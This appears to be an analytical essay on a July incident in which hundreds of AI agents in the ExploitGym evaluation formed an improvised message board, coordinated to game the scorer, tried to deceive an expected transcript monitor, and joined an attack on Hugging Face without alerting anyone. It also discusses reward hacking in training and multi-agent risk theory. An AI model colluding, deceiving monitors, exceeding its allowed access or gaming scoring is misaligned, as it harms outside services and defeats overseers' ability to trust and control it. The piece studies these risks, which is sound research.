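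On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same software repository and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the codes that would count as proof of success, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a model would examine their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, but the agents put much of their effort into deceiving it, spending days on shared projects to make their results look legitimate.

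They organised these projects themselves. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of a predecessor that had the same task, then sent out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work originating with this coordinator. The agents adopted words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" to manage shared resources, and two seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

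Some agents also risked their own tasks for the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scoring works. Several agents with little budget left arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, even though this could make them fail. Other agents pressed them to do it. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that it probably already had almost no chance of success and that the sacrifice was rational.

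The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scoring. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the peak, but did not check the classifications in detail. Of these agents, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. An agent could easily have had both motives.

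Once one agent reported an initial success, participation spread quickly. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Agents could also restrain one another, but seldom did. When one asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied.

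METR acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR warns that the model may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer, so it is unclear how much the collaboration helped them.

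### Did multi-agent training cause it?

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agents' weights did not change in July. The agents learned from one another that week only by reading the board. But their habit of looking for other agents may have come from earlier training.

OpenAI found that agents had left notes for each other during ordinary training runs in May. One agent needed a missing file and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the behaviour. This could have happened if one agent's note helped another earn a reward, since the update would have made leaving and reading notes more likely in every later copy of the model. In that case, the runs resembled hide-and-seek, where all the agents shared one network, although OpenAI had not intended to train these agents together.

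OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from training with the official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial.

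This is the best available evidence that multi-agent training contributed, but it doesn't establish the cause. Out-of-bounds probing of the training infrastructure also increased during one of these runs, and agents that explore more will find more notes. OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model trained without the collaboration tool. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because this was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations to trace such misbehaviour to specific training runs. That will be difficult for outsiders to do for this model, because METR could not query it and OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access.

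On July 6, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the repository and accidentally erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating through the new repository. Since the old messages were gone, the new agents can't have picked up the habit from them. They either learned it in training or worked it out from their situation, in which many of them had impossible tasks and could see traces of one another, but the erasure doesn't show which. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the cause is probably not specific to this model.

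### The case that the results carry over

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that making each agent safe by itself does not guarantee that a group of them will be safe. They divide failures into miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to act together; conflict; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to. They also list seven risk factors, including selection pressure, which favours whatever behaviour succeeds against other agents, and emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that no single member has.

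The July incident fits their description of collusion and perhaps that of emergent agency. METR concluded that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the board's results alone. But a classification of risks does not establish how often they occur, and much of the experimental evidence about learning agents comes from games and simulated markets.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the game results to carry over. The argument for autocurricula requires only that agents pursue reward and that each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so it applies whether the agent is a small network that moves boxes or a large one that writes code. If developers train language models together on a clear reward, the models will have the same incentive to adapt to one another. Language models have already adapted to one another to some degree in self-play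 and pricing experiments.

That argument applies to joint training. For models with fixed weights, the case depends on what they can tell each other in writing. On the July board, an agent posted a working method, others tested and extended it, and hundreds changed their behavior within hours. This can be much faster than training because one clear message can replace thousands of trials.

### Objections and replies

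Pretraining on millions of human documents makes a language model less likely than a randomly initialised network to settle on a strategy as unlike human behaviour as box surfing. The July agents support this objection. Mailboxes, vetoes, project owners and signed messages are all familiar from human organisations, as are groups whose members persuade one another to break the rules.

However, a familiar strategy can still surprise the people running a test. OpenAI's staff knew that people use message boards, but they did not expect isolated agents to build one. Human behaviour also includes cartels, fraud and peer pressure, so models that stay close to it can still be unsafe. Reinforcement learning can also move models away from human behaviour, as the studies of language drift showed. The objection is therefore stronger against claims that deployed models will invent wholly new strategies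 than against claims that groups of them will do things their developers did not foresee.

Another objection is that deployed copies of a model don't learn from each other's successes. When one copy negotiates a good deal for its user, the other copies' weights stay the same, so nothing drives the long sequence of strategies and counter-strategies seen in hide-and-seek. This is the most important difference between deployment and the games. A shared workspace lets agents pass on some of what they learn, but only while the workspace exists and only to agents that can read it.

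Lessons from one generation of models can also reach the next through training data. METR says the research model might have generated data for training other models, but it did not investigate this. OpenAI says it is strengthening its filters for synthetic data that could reinforce misaligned behaviour. Training new models on records of old ones would in effect be a slow version of the outer loop in Policy-Space Response Oracles, with each generation responding to the last. Neither report on the incident shows that this has produced an arms race.

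The third objection is that single-agent explanations often suffice. OpenAI gives several for the July incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating on their own. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library copied it instead and received the full reward.

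These facts explain well why agents looked for shortcuts. They don't explain why some gave up their own chances to help others, or why participation in the attack approached 100% once it was under way. But a lone agent might behave the same way after reading a recording of the board's persuasive messages, without any real interaction. An experiment could check this by giving new agents a frozen copy of the board. If they joined the attack about as often, fixed messages would be enough to produce the behaviour, much as a scripted cheater was enough to teach pricing agents to match price cuts.

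OpenAI says the test ran without the safeguards that protect its products. In preliminary experiments, the company found that its production instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, so the July figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users' agents would behave this way. But the experiments measured a model's tendency to break out, which may be higher when hundreds of other agents are already doing so and offering to help.

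### What a test of many copies adds

Testing many copies together can reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear when a tester runs a few copies separately. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 would think of starting a message board. A tester who runs 100 separate copies has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If 20,000 copies share a workspace, the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

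These numbers are invented, but they show how something very unlikely in one copy can become likely in a large group. The other copies only need to find the board and join in, so they don't have to be inventive.

A group test can also measure how one agent's behaviour changes as others join in, whether the group restrains or encourages its members, and what the group can do that a lone agent can't. For example, only a group can learn what happens after submission, because one agent must submit and another must remain. Groups can also cause damage that no single member would, as in early July, when the volume of agent activity put OpenAI's software repository out of service.

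Such a test has several limits. Most of the July agents were copies of one model, and METR suggests that this helped them understand messages that seemed too short to make sense by themselves. Agents from different companies might cooperate less easily, or compete. Testing copies with fixed weights also can't show what would happen if they kept learning from one another for months. The test isn't a search for the worst case either, because none of the copies is trained to exploit the others. The KataGo attacks succeeded because researchers trained an agent for that purpose. As with an audit of pricing software, the result also depends on which other agents are present.

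A single group test also can't distinguish between the two routes. A developer would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included other agents, and could then test each version alone, with a recorded message board, and with live copies. A difference between the versions would point to joint training. A difference between the live copies and the recording would mean that the agents' responses to one another matter in themselves. The tests would need much stricter isolation than OpenAI's, since the July agents were also supposed to be in a sealed environment.
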